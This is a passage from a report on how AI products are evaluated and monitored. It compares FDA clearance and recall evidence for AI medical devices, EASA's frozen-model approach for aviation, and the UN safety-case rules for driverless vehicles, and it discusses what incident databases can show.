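Most AI medical devices reach the US market through the "510(k)" route, where the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require a prospective study of patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers reported a clinical performance study for half of the devices it examined and explicitly stated that there was none for a quarter. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2% were randomised trials. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, research on whether the devices improve patients' health is even rarer.

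Two studies examined whether devices with less clinical evidence are more likely to be recalled. An FDA recall can be a correction, such as a software patch, that leaves the product on the market.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. Of all 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty.

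Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024. Of these, 43 (4.8%) were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation.

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information on clinical studies | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |
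| Software only | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Before adjustment, devices without a clinical study were recalled three times as often as devices with one. The link weakened when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features of the devices. Missing information on clinical studies was then associated with a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the 95% interval (0.84 to 3.52) included no difference. Hardware had a much clearer association, with a rate 4.45 times as high (1.92 to 10.66), so some recalls of AI devices may concern a faulty scanner or cable. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which could account for part of their stronger result.

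Recalls also depend on how widely a device is used, because faults in a rarely used device are less likely to be noticed. Lee and colleagues found that companies listed on a stock exchange made 53% of the devices in their study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors push these companies to launch early, but listed companies may also sell more devices.

The evidence supports asking for clinical studies before release, but it does not show how many recalls they would prevent. Ren and colleagues' findings on the type of problem may be more useful to an assessor. Of the 31 devices with reported problems in how people used them, 12 were recalled. A nightly test that runs a model on stored images would miss such problems because it leaves out the user.

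### Correct answers arrive late or never

Models often do worse on patients from outside their development data. Fibresolve's first version had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 90% on the developers' validation data. Among the 300 patients described above, these fell to 41% and 87%. Part of the fall came from lower-quality scans, but even on the thinly sliced scans that the software is meant for, sensitivity was only 55%.

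A model's confidence scores can also become unreliable in a new setting. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* reports that a skin-cancer model's calibration drifted when the group of patients changed, and that adjusting a single parameter to local data did not reliably correct the drift.

To notice such a decline, a hospital has to compare the software's output with correct diagnoses. In the Fibresolve study, specialists settled each diagnosis together, using follow-up and, for 95% of patients, surgically removed tissue. An ordinary hospital would have to wait months for some of this information and would never get the rest. One purpose of the software is to spare patients a biopsy, so as doctors come to trust it, they will find out less often whether it was right.

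Doctors' reactions to the software also affect which diagnoses are confirmed, which distorts its measured accuracy. Suppose the software finds 45 of 100 patients with the disease. Doctors order a biopsy for all 55 it missed, but for only nine of the 45 it found, because they trust the software about the other 36. The hospital then has 64 confirmed cases, of which the software found nine, so its sensitivity appears to be 14% instead of 45%. A cancer-screening tool's sensitivity could instead be overestimated. If only flagged patients have a biopsy, the tool will have found every confirmed cancer, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

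Treatment can even prevent the event that the software predicted. For example, an alarm may warn intensive-care staff that a patient will soon become unstable. If a nurse intervenes and the patient stays stable, the alarm looks false in the record. A manufacturer that retrains its model on such records could teach it to ignore the signs that the nurse rightly acted on.

A hospital can reduce these problems by storing each output before anyone acts on it and asking specialists to review a random sample of cases, including those the software did not flag. This works well when an expert can judge an image on sight, but less well when only surgery or years of follow-up would show whether the output was correct. While it waits for those results, the hospital can monitor the inputs for changes, such as images from a new scanner. A change would be a reason to investigate, but would not show whether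 the software had become worse.

### Aviation freezes the model and limits its conditions

Aviation regulators approve a design, and every aircraft of that type has to match it. If a model kept learning on board, a fleet of 100 aircraft would soon have 100 slightly different models, none of which an assessor had examined. Retesting each one would not help where the permitted failure rate is too low to prove by testing. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore concentrates on models that developers train and freeze before approval. Developers can still retrain a model on the ground with flight data, then submit it as a change to the design.

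EASA also classifies AI systems by how much people are involved in their operation. Level 1 systems assist a person, level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and level 3 systems may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

The applicant must also define an "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which the model may operate. For a camera system that locates the runway, the domain might specify daylight, a minimum visibility, a range of approach angles and certain runway markings. The assessor can then check the test data against the domain. If the domain includes wet runways at dusk, the data should contain enough examples of them. The aircraft also needs to detect when it has left the domain, so that the pilots or a conventional system can take over.

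The provider of a CV screener could define a domain in the same way, by listing the occupations, languages and document formats it has tested. That would be harder to do well than for a runway camera, because a program can measure visibility but can't easily detect a change such as the arrival of AI-written cover letters. Freezing a model therefore works best where someone can measure the relevant changes.

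Europe is still developing its aviation rules for AI. EASA opened its first consultation in November 2025, as Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The first proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the AI Act's technical requirements. The areas affected include aircrew, air traffic control, drones and aerodromes.

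In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude many neural networks, even ones that performed very well in tests. The specifications are too new to have produced a record of approved systems in service, so there is no evidence yet of how well aviation's method works for AI.

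### Driverless cars need a safety case

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, which sets uniform provisions for approving vehicles, and a global technical regulation that countries can build into their own laws.

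Neither relies mainly on a fixed test. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the drafters relied more on management, argument and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), likewise notes that the rules do not prescribe a single performance threshold. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the main elements of the draft:

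1. The manufacturer runs a safety management system that covers development, production and use, and assessors audit it.
2. It tests the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and has to show that these methods are credible.
3. It submits a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim, to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
4. After release, it monitors the vehicles and reports critical and significant occurrences to the authorities.

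One claim in a safety case might be that the car stops for pedestrians who step out between parked vehicles at night. Simulation can cover thousands of variations in speed, distance and clothing. Track tests with dummies then show whether the simulated braking distances match real ones, and road tests show whether the sensors work despite headlights and rain. If a car in service later hits a pedestrian in this situation, the crash report is evidence against that claim, and engineers know which part of the safety case to re-examine.

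This structure suits learned systems because it can combine many kinds of evidence, but it depends heavily on the assessor. Without a pass mark, two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions. Manufacturers also write the case to win approval, so the assessor has to look for the hazards they left out.

Important details were still unsettled shortly before adoption, including thresholds for system updates and the practical side of in-service monitoring, according to a May 2026 list of further work, also on GlobalAutoRegs. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gave late July 2026 as the date of entry into force, although new UN vehicle regulations usually take effect only after countries have had six months to object. Either way, the reporting system has had little time to produce data. In *First UN Global Regulations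 on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, calls the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

### Who tests, what may change and what ends an approval

| | Medical devices in the US | Aircraft in the EU | Driverless vehicles under UN rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The manufacturer tests, and the FDA reviews the results. | The applicant tests, and EASA assesses the evidence. | The manufacturer tests, and the authority assesses the safety case and an audit of safety management. |
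| What may change without new approval | Minor changes, and changes in an authorised plan | Not the frozen model, because retraining changes the approved design | Unsettled, as work on thresholds for updates continues |
| What can lead to withdrawal or correction | A serious fault, or a departure from the change plan | An unsafe condition in the approved design | Evidence, including incident reports, that vehicles no longer meet the rules |

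In all three sectors the manufacturer does most of the testing, as it does under the AI Act. The regulator's main advantage over a customer is that it can demand evidence and refuse approval. In all three regimes people decide whether to withdraw a product, whereas ETSI's living certificate could let software revoke an approval. Leaving the decision to people is slower, but a hospital or airline needs time to arrange a replacement before it stops using a product. All three regimes also assume that the manufacturer knows when its system changes, but the provider of a CV screener built on a hosted model may not know when that model changes.

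### What incident reports can establish

The FDA's main source on harm after release is MAUDE, a database of reports about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the two products are unsafe, because their makers may be unusually diligent about reporting.

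Calculating a failure rate from reports requires knowing how often people use the product. The glucose monitor had 275 reports, while a platform for monitoring hospital patients had two, both about emergency alerts that never reached the right person. If the monitor had taken 27.5 million readings and the platform had sent 20,000 alerts, the monitor would have one report per 100,000 uses and the platform one per 10,000. The platform would then have the higher rate despite having far fewer reports. Under-reporting also makes the true rates higher than the calculated ones, by an unknown amount. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* describes both limitations for a heart device without AI, so they are not specific to machine learning.

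Reports also contain little information about causes. Of those that Babic and colleagues examined, 32% lacked the date of the event and all lacked its location. Two reports recorded deaths but did not attribute them to the device. Another recorded an injury after heart-analysis software had wrongly cleared a patient, and the company traced the error to a mistake by one of its analysts. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* found that comparing countries is also difficult, because regulators use different terms and levels of detail, and device categories have no codes for AI.

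Some failures do not show up in individual reports. If software estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients and only 30 have it, the software is badly wrong, but no single case proves it. Babic and colleagues note that gradual drift is not a reportable event either.

Incident reports are still good evidence that a particular fault can happen. The two reports of lost alerts are enough to justify testing alert delivery on every similar platform. Engineers can turn each confirmed incident into a permanent test case, which helps with faults that nobody anticipated when writing the original tests. But a long period without reports is weak evidence of safety unless people used the product heavily and would have noticed and reported its failures.

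Driverless cars should eventually provide better figures, because cars record their mileage and a collision is hard to overlook. Authorities could calculate incidents per million miles if manufacturers report the mileage and agree on what counts as a significant incident. For medical AI, Babic and colleagues propose quarterly reports on performance and on changes in training data and conditions of use. If these reports also included the number of times the device was used, regulators could calculate rates for medical AI too. Adding this number would take manufacturers little extra work when the software already logs every case.
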